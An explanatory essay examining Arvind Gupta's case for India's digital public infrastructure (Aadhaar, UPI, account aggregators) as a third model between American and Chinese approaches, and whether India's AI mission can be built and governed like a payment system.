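# Arvind Gupta on India's digital public infrastructure as a model for governing AI

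## Arvind Gupta and how India Stack works

Arvind Gupta is an Indian technologist and policy advocate who co-founded and heads the Digital India Foundation, a think tank on technology policy. Since about 2010 India has built a set of shared digital systems for identity, payments and personal data, known together as India Stack. Gupta presents these systems abroad as a way of organising technology that follows neither American companies nor the Chinese state, and he extends the argument to artificial intelligence. (He is not the Arvind Gupta who served as India's deputy national security adviser and who also speaks on foreign policy.)

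From 2010 to 2017, Gupta headed the information technology department of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), now India's governing party, and he helped lead Narendra Modi's digital campaign in the 2014 election. In the Stimson Center's podcast interview *Arvind Gupta* (2026), he traces some of the thinking behind India Stack to that campaign. He says he began working on Digital India, the government's digitisation programme, in 2014, the year before its launch. He also ran MyGov, the government's platform for citizen participation, and was a founding member of iSPIRT, a volunteer group of technologists that worked on India Stack.

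His current posts keep him close to the same systems. NPS Trust's *Dr. Arvind Gupta*, the official biography from the pension trust whose board he joined in January 2026, lists him on the advisory council of the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), which lets buyers and sellers on different shopping apps trade with one another. Ashoka University's *Arvind Gupta*, a faculty profile, lists him on ONDC's board instead. He has served on the board of the state-run Digital India Corporation, and his doctoral research used India's payment system as its case study. He also advises the venture capital firm Kalaari Capital, and in its profile of him, *Dr Arvind Gupta*, he names India's digital infrastructure as a particular interest. Gupta knows the systems he recommends from the inside, but because he helped build them and his foundation promotes them abroad as part of its work, his claims about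 them need checking against documents he did not write.

### Shared rails

Systems of this kind are called digital public infrastructure, or DPI. India put the idea before the G20 during its presidency in 2023. According to the summary in Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, the leaders' New Delhi declaration that year defined DPI as digital systems that public and private actors build on open standards and that deliver services at the scale of a whole society. *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure* (Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma, 2025) quotes a fuller definition from India's own G20 task force in 2024. It begins "a set of shared digital systems which are secure and interoperable", and also requires equitable access to public and private services, under rules that promote competition and respect human rights. Interoperable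 means that products from different makers work together. Rajkotwala and Jadhav add that no Indian statute defines DPI, so calling a system DPI places no legal duty on whoever runs it.

Neither wording requires the state to own the system or anyone to publish source code. People who write about India Stack often confuse open standards with open-source software. An open standard is a public specification that anyone may build to, while open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and reuse.

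Promoters often compare DPI to a railway. In Srinivasan and colleagues' version, the government lays the track, the software building blocks are the signals, and the apps are the trains, which public bodies and private companies run. The comparison explains the economics fairly well, since a new lender or payment app connects once to a common system instead of building its own identity register or negotiating with every bank in the country. It describes ownership less well, because the government does not lay all the track. A statutory authority runs the identity system, while a company owned by banks runs the payment system. A system can also publish its technical standards without releasing its software, just as a railway can publish its gauge but keep its signalling software private.

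### Identity and documents

Most of the rest of India Stack relies on Aadhaar, the biometric identity system. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a statutory body, records a resident's fingerprints, irises, photograph and basic details such as name and address, and issues a twelve-digit number. To authenticate someone, a bank or welfare office sends UIDAI the number with a fresh fingerprint or iris scan, or with a one-time code that UIDAI sent to the person's registered phone. UIDAI compares this with the record in its central database and replies only with a yes or no.

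In an electronic identity check (e-KYC, after the banking term "know your customer"), UIDAI returns a digitally signed record with the customer's name, address, date of birth and photograph, if the customer agrees. The bank can then open an account without photocopies or a visit. *Five Factors to Guess in Surviving the World Digital Transformation Journey* (Gupta, 2024) cites the World Bank as saying that the cost of signing up a customer fell from $25 to less than $1. A saving of that size would explain why banks and telephone companies adopted Aadhaar so quickly, even while its compulsory uses were before the Supreme Court. Enrolments have reached nearly 1.4 billion, according to government figures that Rajkotwala and Jadhav report.

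DigiLocker, which the electronics ministry runs, does a similar job for documents. A transport office or an examination board connects its register to the service. The user calls up a driving licence or a certificate from the issuer's records and passes it to an employer or a bank. Because the document comes from the issuer, the recipient does not have to trust a scan. Users can also upload their own scans, but these lack that assurance.

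Both systems are centrally operated. Approved organisations connect to them through common interfaces, and UIDAI controls the Aadhaar register, which is a single database. India also promotes an open-source identity platform abroad, called MOSIP, and sources disagree about whether Aadhaar is built on it. Rajkotwala and Jadhav write that a foreign government can build its own register on the open-source platform "underlying Aadhaar". In Outlook Business' *India has missed the bus to scale UPI globally*, however, Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT says that Aadhaar in its current form would not scale globally, and that MOSIP began in 2018 as a new system for the rest of the world. Sharma is closer to the work and is probably right, which means that a country adopting MOSIP gets a related system rather than Aadhaar itself.

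### Payments

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets customers of different banks and apps pay one another instantly. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a not-for-profit company founded in 2008, owns and operates it. CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that NPCI's shareholders are banks and payment companies, not the government. However, state-owned banks hold the majority, and a writer in The India Forum (2026) argues that this makes NPCI a government company in law. India's Central Information Commission has decided that it is not one.

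NPCI's *Unified Payments Interface Procedural Guidelines*, an early edition of the rulebook that binds all members, sets out how a payment works. Suppose a customer buys cloth for 500 rupees. When she installed her payment app, it automatically sent an encrypted text message that tied her phone number to that handset. She also chose an address of the form name@provider, which stands in for her account number. In the shop she scans the trader's code, enters the amount and types her PIN. NPCI supplies the PIN box as a software library that apps embed, so the app's company does not see what she types. The library encrypts the PIN, and NPCI decrypts it, encrypts it again for her bank and sends it on. Her bank checks the PIN and debits her account, and the trader's bank then credits his account.

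All this takes seconds. The banks settle later, when NPCI works out the net amount each owes and the money moves between their accounts at the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank.

At first only banks could offer UPI apps. Technology companies now take part through a sponsoring bank, and two of them, PhonePe and Google Pay, carry most of the traffic. NPCI approves each participant, writes the rules and can audit anyone on the network. It also runs its own app, BHIM, on the same network.

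Gupta's best-known figure is that UPI carried 22 billion transactions in a month. He gave it in the Stimson interview, published on 5 June 2026, and said it was for the previous month. The central bank counted 22.64 billion in March and 22.35 billion in April, according to RBI's *Payment System Indicators* (2026). The title of Open's *UPI Hits Record 23.2 Billion Transactions in May 2026* (2026) gives the May figure. Gupta was therefore right to the nearest billion if he meant April, and slightly low if he meant May. Volumes have since been higher, at 25.47 billion in October and 24.72 billion in November, according to the NPCI data in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026).

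UPI payments are mostly small. In the first half of 2026, UPI carried 86.7% of India's payment transactions but only 9.6% of their value, and the average payment was 1,297 rupees, according to central bank figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). Large transfers go through older systems.

### Whether UPI is open source

Gupta's statement in *Five Factors* that UPI's "peer-to-peer payment technology has been made open source" is less well supported. In the rulebook, NPCI calls itself the "owner, network operator, service provider, and coordinator" of the network and keeps the intellectual property. Banks may not pass its software libraries to merchants unmodified, and a suspended member may not tell outsiders what it has learnt about the network. Such terms are incompatible with open-source software. The rulebook dates from UPI's early years,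 but NPCI still describes itself as the platform's owner and operator.

The claim may have grown out of the fact that NPCI builds with other people's open-source software. *The Open Source Revolution in Digital Payments*, by NPCI's technology chief and a colleague, Kanvaty and Varghese, describes how the corporation moved from proprietary products, whose vendors controlled every upgrade, to free tools such as Kafka for streaming data and Cassandra for storing it. By July 2026 almost everything at NPCI ran on such software, according to Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure. But using open-source code is different from publishing one's own, which NPCI has also begun to do recently. Its releases include a tool for managing blockchain networks, a language model for payment queries and some fraud-detection models. Superuser does not list the system that moves the money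 among them.

After the pandemic, FOSS United, an Indian non-profit that promotes free and open-source software, wrote to NPCI's chief executive to ask NPCI to release UPI's specifications and software, which implies that neither was open at the time. The group also objected to calling the BHIM app's code "open source". NPCI shared that code with regulated companies under bilateral agreements.

UPI is better described as an interoperable system with common specifications, which one central operator runs for the members it admits. Gupta is right that it is interoperable. The distinction hardly affects people who pay with UPI, but a government that wants its own version cannot simply download the software. It has to reach an agreement with NPCI or write the software itself.

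### A loan, from application to expiry

The remaining layer of India Stack deals with personal data. Under the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), data moves between institutions only with the person's recorded consent. In finance, companies called account aggregators manage consent and relay the data. They are licensed by the RBI and may not lend money themselves. Gupta calls DEPA the central part of the stack and a "techno-legal" framework, meaning that law enforces some of its rules and technical design enforces others. He identifies credit as its first major use.

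For example, suppose a small trader who sells cloth in Jaipur wants to borrow 200,000 rupees to buy stock before the festival season. She has no property to pledge and no audited accounts. She receives most of her takings through UPI, so her bank statement is a fair record of her business. But her own bank holds the statement, and she is applying to a different one.

1. She applies in the lender's app. An e-KYC check confirms who she is, and she sends her business registration from DigiLocker.
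2. The lender asks for her data through an account aggregator. The request names the account, the period (say, the last twelve months), the purpose, the number of times the lender may fetch the data, how long it may keep them, and the date on which the consent runs out.
3. She signs in to the aggregator, links her bank account with a one-time code from her bank, reads the request and approves it. She could also refuse. The aggregator turns her approval into a digitally signed consent record.
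4. The lender asks for the statement under that consent and supplies a fresh encryption key. Her bank checks the signature and the dates, encrypts the statement so that only the lender can open it, and hands it to the aggregator.
5. The aggregator passes the encrypted file on. The lender opens it, works out her monthly takings and existing repayments, and makes its decision.
6. On the expiry date the consent lapses, and her bank refuses any further request made under it. She can also revoke it earlier, with the same effect.

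The aggregator cannot read the statement because it never holds the key, and the RBI's rules forbid it to store the data. In this respect, users need to trust the intermediary less than they do with UPI, where, under NPCI's early rulebook, the operator decrypts each PIN before passing it on. But the aggregator does know who the trader is, where she banks, which lender asked for her records, and when and why it asked. Someone who could see only that she had approached five lenders in a month would have a fair idea of how her business was doing.

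The protection is strongest before the data move, because the trader's bank can automatically refuse to send a statement without valid consent. The consent record states how long the lender may keep the data, but once the lender has opened the file, encryption cannot delete the lender's copy or stop an employee from sending it elsewhere. Gupta said in the interview that a bank which receives personal data for a credit decision "cannot go and tie up with Google" and share them. That is correct as a statement of the rules, but at that stage enforcement depends on inspectors and courts, as it would for a paper statement. The trader does hold a signed record of exactly what she agreed to, which would help her in a dispute. She is less free to refuse consent if every lender she approaches turns away applicants who do not give it.

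## Gupta's case for a third model

Gupta starts from records like the Jaipur trader's bank statement and asks who gains from them. In the June 2026 Stimson Center interview, he sorts the world's technology industries by what they do with people's data. He calls the American model "data for capitalization", in which companies collect data, make money from it and grow to be worth trillions of dollars. He calls the Chinese model "data for surveillance" and finds private and state capital there hard to tell apart. He calls India's model "data for development", meaning that technology should bring in the people at the bottom of the economy. He adds, "on a lighter note", a fourth model for Europe, "data for regulation".

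He drew a similar contrast in *Five Factors*, and that version is easier to test. BRICS Business Magazine dates the page December 2024, but Gupta probably wrote the text in mid-2023, because he cites payment figures for May 2023 and calls India's data protection law, which Parliament passed that August, a bill. He writes that Indian policymakers in the mid-2010s could have encouraged private platforms, as the United States had, or promoted government-owned ones, as China had. Technologists and officials instead developed a "third option", in which public and private bodies together provide shared systems and companies build services on them. He attributes the choice to India's population, which included far more poor households that the state needed to reach with welfare.

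The earlier contrast is about who owns and runs the platforms, which anyone can look up. It is harder to say what data are "for". An Indian lender reads the trader's statement to earn interest, much as an American lender would, and Gupta himself says that companies in both countries want data to lend more. The way the systems are organised supports his case better than the slogans do.

Others in Indian policy circles make the same contrast. Srinivasan and colleagues place India midway between private "walled gardens" and states that choose, build and run the technology themselves. A May 2026 summary on *DPI for AI in India*, a page by the Mumbai think tank Gateway House, describes a hybrid of global innovation and local control. According to the summary, this hybrid could, if it succeeds, offer the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) an alternative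 to American and Chinese systems.

### Who builds and who benefits

Gupta calls the American and Chinese models "top-down" and India's "bottom-up". By "bottom-up" he partly means that poor people come first. His main example is the 550 million bank accounts that India has opened with no minimum balance, for which Aadhaar supplied a cheap identity check. In *Five Factors* he reports that just over half of Indian adults had an account in 2014 and that more than 99% of households now have access to banking. The comparison overstates the change, because the first figure counts adults and the second counts a household if any member has an account.

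He also means that many companies should build on the shared systems. He wants to "let a hundred unicorns bloom" on India Stack (a unicorn is a start-up worth at least a billion dollars), and he suggests that India might aim for 500 big start-ups instead of five or ten giants. He reasons that shared systems lower costs, so a new lender mainly needs a good way to judge borrowers rather than a giant's capital.

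Gupta credits the state with a role in the systems' growth. In a late 2017 Harvard Business Review article, he and Philip Auerswald described India as a story of "government-led digital disruption", according to Zee Business' *India moves into future at an unprecedented rate*. Demonetisation, the government's overnight cancellation of high-value banknotes, had taken place in November 2016. NextBillion's *How India Is Moving Toward a Digital-First Economy* reproduces a passage in which the two writers say that monthly transactions on a government payment system created in 2016 rose from 100,000 that October to 76 million a year later. Gupta still says that demonetisation gave digital payments their impetus.

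Cancelling people's cash was an extremely top-down payment policy, so UPI's early growth is weak evidence for what open systems achieve by being open. But UPI kept growing after new notes replaced the old ones, so the cancellation explains its early growth much better than its growth in the decade since.

### How private standards create a gatekeeper

In *Five Factors*, Gupta also explains why giants form, and this explanation is the most substantial part of his case. He calls the usual business model of large technology companies "intraoperability", meaning that products work together inside one company's platform, on standards that the company sets.

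The company attracts customers with discounts, loyalty programmes and other incentives. Sellers and developers follow the customers and shape their products and marketing to fit the platform's policies. Because the platform's standards are private property, outsiders cannot examine how the company designed them. Eventually the company can charge for access, visibility and each new customer, at prices small local businesses cannot afford. As evidence, Gupta cites two fines, of 13.38 billion and 9.36 billion rupees, that the Competition Commission of India imposed for abuse of a dominant position in mobile devices and in app-store payments. He does not name the company fined, which was Google.

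Interoperability interrupts this process early. Because UPI works across apps, a trader does not have to join whichever app has the most customers. UPI still becomes more useful as more people join, but the benefit goes to everyone on the network. If an app treats its users badly, they can switch to a rival and still pay the same people.

This weakens the gatekeepers but does not remove them. PhonePe and Google Pay still carry most UPI traffic, so a common standard has not produced hundreds of payment companies of similar size. Someone also has to run the standard. Gupta describes intraoperability as a system in which "a centralized platform controls the network, decides standards and specifications" and attracts others to take part. NPCI, which owns UPI and sets its rules, fits that description rather well.

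Unlike Google, NPCI is a not-for-profit company, and Gupta points out that India has abolished the merchant discount rate, the fee that a shop normally pays on each digital payment. It would be more accurate for him to claim that someone will always hold the gatekeeper's power, and that a not-for-profit operator has less reason to abuse it. That is still a good argument for UPI, but it depends on how the operator behaves and who supervises it, and open standards alone do not determine either.

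### Rules in the design

A techno-legal approach is meant to prevent some of the harm in advance, rather than fine a company afterwards. Carnegie India (2023) describes the general idea as letting regulators "embed legal obligations directly into the architecture of the infrastructure". Gupta's example is DEPA, which he says follows a principle of "optimal ignorance", as when the account aggregator could not read the trader's statement.

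Gupta wants more than a privacy law partly because cost no longer limits how much data companies collect, so something else has to. In the 1960s and 1970s, memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, which later caused the Y2K problem. He says in the Stimson Center interview that storage is now so cheap that "nobody's deleting stuff any longer", and that big technology companies will find ways to make money from whatever they keep.

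Gupta does, however, want lenders to use "alternate data" from outside a person's financial records, so that they can match more people with the right loan at the right rate. Some of this data, such as a person's location, is sensitive, and he relies on DEPA to let people share it for their own benefit without losing control of it. As lenders ask for more kinds of data, it matters more whether borrowers can really refuse.

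In 2023 Gupta described the techno-legal approach as something India and Europe had worked out together, with Europe supplying the law and India supplying the engineering in the form of DEPA. He thought that the General Data Protection Regulation had set the world's benchmark for privacy, and that Europe's newer acts on digital services and markets gave small businesses a fairer chance. This is the approach at its most persuasive, because engineering is needed to physically stop a bank from sending out a file, and law is needed to decide what counts as a fair use of it.

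Gupta comes closest to applying the approach to AI when he discusses elections. He thinks politicians may use AI-made or AI-translated speech if they disclose it. He also thinks genuine videos should carry a watermark and the authorities should have fakes taken down. He argues that if honest users avoid the technology because others abuse it, the abusers will win.

The technical half of this is much weaker than it is in DEPA. A bank can refuse a request that lacks valid consent, because the data have to come from the bank. Someone can make a fake video of the prime minister without any system's approval. A missing watermark is also weak evidence of a fake as long as most genuine videos have none. Disclosure rules may still be worth having, but they mainly affect people who are already willing to follow them.

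### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

Gupta judges digital sovereignty by whether critical services would keep running if foreign ones stopped. If a conflict in the Middle East cut the data links between India and the United States, he says, India's financial sector should keep working. It therefore needs data centres, software and skilled staff in India. Financial data must be stored in the country, although companies may keep copies abroad for analysis. Domestic storage also lets Indian investigators pursue fraud without seeking permission from abroad. He cites Russia as a warning because it "became too dependent" on American technology before the war in Ukraine and suffered for it.

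Gupta does not want India to make everything itself. Foreign companies may develop the software, as long as the business concerned or the government has "final control of the whole stack". Where India cannot replace foreign hardware, it can inspect and certify it to make sure it contains no back door.

Gupta also scores countries' sovereignty from 0 to 100. He puts India at 40 to 50 and the United States at about 60, and says 90 is the most any country can achieve. The United States loses marks because it relies on engineers in India and on hardware from Taiwan, whose makers in turn need lenses from Korea and Japan and machines from the Netherlands. He gives no method for the scores, so they are best read as illustrating that every country depends on others. A single score also doesn't show where a country is dependent. India could raise its score by making more of its own television chips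 and remain just as dependent on imported AI chips.

Gupta wants India to start with memory and the simpler chips used in cars, televisions, phones and security cameras, and to leave an equivalent of Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI data centres, until later. The simpler chips are easier to replace, and making them would create jobs, reduce imports and lower the risk of hidden malware. He had already warned in *Five Factors* that chipmaking would take long-term partnerships, which he compared to transfers of military technology. India had offered $10 billion in incentives, against $53 billion in the United States and $30 billion in the European Union, and its research spending had stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% of GDP since 1996. Given those limits, his order of priorities is sensible industrial policy, though it means India will keep buying its most advanced AI chips abroad for some time.

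Gupta is open to foreign technology, except from China. He supports India's ban of June 2020 and says that Chinese platforms had interfered with the country's security and public debate. He describes it as a ban on "all Chinese platforms", but the order that month covered 59 apps, including TikTok, and later orders added others. He is proud that India built a 5G network without Chinese technology and still has, by his account, the world's cheapest internet access.

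Gupta treats American companies differently. "Big tech is nobody's friend," he says, but he also calls India a "partner in resilience" for the West and recommends friendshoring, which means moving supply chains to trusted countries. He estimates that 97% or 98% of India's phone users have Android, which belongs to Google, the company that the competition authority fined. India's third model is therefore closer to the American model than to the Chinese one. India excludes many Chinese products, but it relies on American ones and tries to regulate them.

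### From payments to AI

AI takes up little of either the interview or the article. In 2023 Gupta endorsed the EU's draft AI Act. According to Global Solutions Initiative's *Building Trust*, he was due to speak at a session on digital infrastructure for AI during the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The organisers' account, *Shaping a Pro-Human AI Future*, calls the design of digital infrastructure "the primary lever" for keeping societies governable. This is the organisers' statement, though Gupta may well agree with it. In June 2026 he called AI "the new battleground" while discussing control over data, and he set out his views on AI in elections.

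The larger proposal, that India should develop AI as a public good and offer it to the Global South, has to be assembled from these remarks and from what he says about digital infrastructure in general. By a public good he means something that everyone can use, and not only the well off. The argument would run like this:

1. Whoever controls a platform on which others depend can dictate terms to them. *Gupta states this about search engines, app stores, online shopping and social media, but not about AI.*
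2. AI is becoming such a platform, and American and Chinese organisations control the leading systems. *This has to be inferred. His "battleground" remark points towards it, but he does not explain how an AI company would gain a gatekeeper's power.*
3. Shared systems with common standards prevent that kind of control and let many companies compete. *He states this about digital public infrastructure, with payments as his main example.*
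4. The ingredients of AI can be shared in the same way. *This has to be inferred. He comes closest on data, when he says that India's are unusually varied and that more of them would improve the algorithms behind lending.*
5. Law and technical design together can keep the shared systems safe. *He states this about personal data. On AI he has endorsed disclosure, watermarks and, in 2023, the European draft.*
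6. A country can keep enough control while using foreign technology. *He states this about technology in general, and he has AI in mind too when he says that India wants "good control" rather than absolute control.*
7. Other developing countries are similar enough to India to benefit from the same approach. *He states this about digital public infrastructure. Any developing country with a large poor population, he argues, needs a fair and efficient way to deliver welfare, and countries should work together on "global digital public goods". The extension to AI has to be inferred.*

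The conclusion that India should build AI as a public good and share it abroad is likewise an inference about Gupta's views. The Indian government has come closer to saying this outright. In remarks from the February summit, published as *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026), the minister called for common compute as a public good and for a techno-legal approach to the harms of AI. Gupta uses the same terms, but that does not show that he shares the government's position.

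The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If the expensive parts of AI cannot be shared as a payment standard can, we can learn little about AI from UPI's success. The seventh premise is also less secure than it looks. Gupta says that India's IT industry employs about five million people directly and that the country produces a million engineers a year. About 3% of the industry's work was for India in 2014, and about 15% is now. A country without such an industry would probably have to adopt Indian systems instead of building its own, and by Gupta's test of sovereignty it would then depend on India. He could answer that the adopting country would keep final control, but it would need the right to run and change the system and enough engineers to do so.

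### Final control, and the joke about Europe

Bottom-up development is compatible, up to a point, with final control by a business or the government. A bank can buy software from a hundred small suppliers and still decide what runs on its computers. If Gupta means only that the operator of a critical service should be able to overrule its foreign suppliers, he is not contradicting himself.

Gupta goes further on social media. He argues that platforms must not show content in India that the country prohibits, and his grounds for removal include national security, the public interest, market manipulation and harm to democracy. This gives the government the final decision, on grounds broad enough to cover a good deal of ordinary criticism.

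Gupta says this model differs from China's because China lacks India's democratic norms. In *Five Factors*, he writes that Indians trusted Aadhaar because a public authority has to meet high standards of transparency and accountability. By that reasoning, courts, elections and a free press protect people more than the technology does. A government that faced none of these checks could use the same identity register and consent system for the surveillance he objects to.

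His emphasis has also changed with his audience. In a 2023 article for a magazine about the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and others), he named China and Russia among the possible partners for chipmaking and praised Indian cooperation with Russia on data. Speaking to an American think tank in 2026, he stressed friendshoring with the West and a telephone network free of Chinese equipment. India had banned Chinese apps three years before the 2023 article, so events after it do not fully explain the difference.

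His change of view on Europe matters more for AI. In 2023 he thought the EU's draft AI Act "best placed to regulate the growing deployment" of AI, and he credited Europe with putting users' safety first. By 2026 he was joking that Europe regulates big technology companies, makes money out of them and does "nothing else". The two views are compatible, since he could admire the law and still think Europe has built too little. The 2023 praise may also have been the exception, since in 2017 he and Auerswald had commended India for speeding up digital disruption when it could have slowed it down.

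Gupta used to draw half of his techno-legal approach from European law, but in the Stimson Center interview he presents DEPA as a techno-legal framework by itself. DEPA controls who may receive personal data. It cannot check whether a model trained on that data is accurate, fair or safe, and the European act was written to address such questions. In the interview, Gupta proposes disclosure, watermarks and takedowns for fake videos, but nothing comparable for an AI system that wrongly refuses someone a loan.

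## Whether AI can be built and governed like a payment system

The Indian government is already trying to share the expensive parts of AI, as Gupta's argument requires. Its IndiaAI Mission subsidises processors, collects datasets and backs companies that train Indian models.

### What the government has built

The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1 billion), according to Gateway House's *DPI for AI and AI for DPI* (2026). Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, cites an estimate that more than 40% of the money goes to compute, which mostly means graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

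Data-centre companies bid to supply these chips to the shared pool by the hour, so the government does not buy them. The lowest bids have averaged about 115 rupees an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Start-ups and researchers pay about 65 rupees, well under a dollar, and the subsidy covers the difference. An early Business Standard editorial predicted that the compute budget would pay for only 1,000 to 1,500 high-end GPUs. By August 2025 the pool had more than 38,000, so paying by the hour provided far more GPUs for the money. But Gateway House gave the same figure a year later, and the government's target is 100,000.

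Use of the pool is harder to judge. In August 2026 the government told parliament that it had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running day and night, 38,000 GPUs would supply that many hours in about ten days. If the total covers every user, subsidised work has used very little of the pool. A senior official said in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare hours abroad.

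Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described Indian AI companies struggling to find chips, memory and power. Both accounts could be true if the companies want newer chips or larger clusters than the public pool offers, or if they find the application process too slow.

Bhashini, the government's translation platform, looks more like India Stack. A public office or a company connects its service to Bhashini, much as a payment app connects to UPI. If a farmer asks a question aloud in Marathi, one model turns the speech into text, another translates it, and a third can turn the translated answer into speech. In December 2023, Prime Minister Modi used Bhashini to translate a Hindi speech live for Tamil visitors in Varanasi.

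The mission supports Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru that has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learnt. Sarvam is one of 20 applicants the government has selected to build large or small models, and the applicants keep the intellectual property. In June 2026 the government was about to take a 1% or 2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The accompanying funding round valued the company at $1.5 billion. This part of the mission is more like venture capital than like UPI, which a not-for-profit company runs. Sarvam has investors to satisfy, and it sets the terms on which others may build on its models.

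### The case for using the same rails

The government's fullest statement of policy is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which a committee drafted for the electronics ministry. The committee recommends integrating AI with DPI, arguing that poorer countries often cannot afford to deploy AI at scale and that DPI gives them a cheaper way to do it. A crop-insurance service, for instance, could use Aadhaar to identify a farmer, Bhashini to talk to her and UPI to pay her claim, so its developer would only have to add the AI. The *DPI-AI Framework* (2026), by researchers in Bangalore, similarly treats AI as a component of existing public systems rather than a separate product.

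This is a fairly convincing claim about delivering AI to people. The government says the mission's competitions had put 20 AI systems into use in public institutions by August 2026, but that number does not show whether the systems work well. According to the project page for Princeton University's *Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) and Artificial Intelligence (AI) in India*, the claims for combining the two "have not been rigorously examined or tested".

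Some supporters want the state to help make the technology as well. Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment* draws on the example of C-DOT, a public laboratory that designed a cheap telephone switch for rural conditions. C-DOT passed the design to several Indian manufacturers, whose competition brought prices down. This precedent suits UPI well but AI models less so, because a manufacturer can keep making a good telephone switch for years, whereas Sarvam launched its 105-billion-parameter model early in 2026 and was already planning a far larger one by November.

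### Kapur and Narayanan's objection

Just as the AI Impact Summit opened in February 2026, The Indian Express published *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical*, by Akash Kapur of the think tank New America and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Kapur and Narayanan (2026) admire the spread of DPI and want governments to learn from it, but they object to using it as a complete plan for public spending on AI.

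They start from a tension within digital public infrastructure, which relies on the state to create markets. This tension matters little when the shared system is cheap. But AI needs a lot of capital while governments are short of money, so a state that pays for it takes a larger risk and may also crowd out private investors.

They are especially doubtful about paying for national models. They call frontier models, the most capable at any given time, "prohibitively expensive and ever-more commoditised". Open alternatives are often only months behind and are good enough for most public purposes, so a government would do better to adapt an open model to local conditions than to train its own. Vision IAS's *On building and funding public AI, governments must be tactical* (2026), a summary for civil-service candidates, adds that the two writers warn against concentrating on data centres, because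 demand varies and the independence they offer is illusory.

Kapur and Narayanan still favour infrastructure if it is light and frugal. According to the same summary, they recommend good datasets, translation modules and speech recognition for neglected languages, citing Bhashini as an example. They also want governments to pay directly for useful tools that companies neglect, such as farming chatbots and disease-tracking tools, and for training staff to use them.

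Their argument therefore supports one part of India's programme and counts against two others, the GPU pool and the national models. Eight months later, the official complained about low uptake, which bears out their warning about demand.

### What the public money buys

Once the banks have connected to UPI, one more payment costs very little. Adding compute is more expensive, because an hour of GPU time used by one team is unavailable to everyone else, and someone has to pay for the next hour.

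But UPI costs money to run. Shops pay no fee, so banks and payment companies bear much of the cost, and the government partly compensates them. For the 2024–25 financial year, the cabinet approved about 15 billion rupees to reward banks and their partners for handling small payments to small shops. UPI carried about 186 billion payments that year, so the subsidy came to roughly 0.08 rupees per payment.

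In total, though, 15 billion rupees is more than the mission planned to spend on compute each year, which was about 9 billion, or 45 billion over five years. UPI's advantage is its low cost per use, but the state still spends heavily on it, and the bill may grow. Kunal Walia of the consultancy Dalberg Advisors says in Webindia123's *Sustainable funding models needed to support India's digital public infrastructure* that donors and government paid for much of the early development, but nobody has settled who will pay to run and secure the systems as fraud increases.

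The government is now taking on more of the financial risk in compute. In its latest bidding round, which will add 10,000 GPUs, it plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and hand it out as people apply. If it buys every hour at the earlier average price, it will pay about 50 billion rupees, nearly half of the mission's original budget. It will get 438 million hours, about 47 times as many as it had approved by August. The plan will give suppliers the greater certainty they asked for, but taxpayers will bear the loss if too few people apply.

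A payment system also stays useful longer than the chips used for AI. UPI turned ten in August 2026 and still works in the same basic way, while Sahdev expects a GPU to be out of date within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. He argues that the government should spend more on data, especially in Indian languages, because competition will make compute cheaper anyway. The October shortages suggest that he is too confident about falling compute prices, at least in the short run, and a subsidy can help a small team that would otherwise be outbid. His argument for data is stronger, because one team can use a dataset without taking it away from another.

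AIKosh, the mission's platform for datasets and models, grew from 1,500 datasets in August 2025 to more than 9,500 by February 2026. According to GovInsider's *India looks towards a DPI approach to open up AI infrastructure*, a government paper suggests that countries begin with "lighter weight elements" such as directories, common descriptions of data and access protocols. These are the parts of AI that most resemble a payment standard. A directory of processors can help researchers find a free one, but it does not add capacity when all of them are in use.

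### Foreign models on Indian rails

Even a well-funded public system might end up delivering foreign AI. Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of the IT company Infosys and an architect of Aadhaar, thinks India should concentrate on uses of AI and become the world's "AI use-case capital". Amitabh Kant, who represented India in the G20 negotiations, also argues in Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race* that the country can become an AI power without building the biggest models.

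Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's co-founder, thinks this could make India a "digital colony". In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), he compares the present with the time when India exported cotton and imported cloth. He says Indians now send their questions abroad, where companies use the data to improve their models, which then attract more Indian users. Raghavan is selling an alternative to those models, and his account is too sweeping, since many business contracts forbid AI companies to train on a customer's data. But a foreign supplier could cut off a service even if it never trained on its customers' data.

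That danger became less theoretical in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to advanced AI. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) reported that the restriction had strengthened Raghavan's case against Nilekani's. The restriction also supports Kapur and Narayanan's advice to use open models, because a government that orders a company to stop serving customers abroad cannot take back models that people in India have already downloaded.

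Sarvam now sells something close to this compromise. In November it opened Token Factory, a service that offers its own and foreign models through a single interface and runs them on GPUs in India. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, note that several of the open models are Chinese and that some people object to a state-backed company building a business on them. They consider these objections legitimate, but put more of the blame on the government for picking champions without developing the industry around them.

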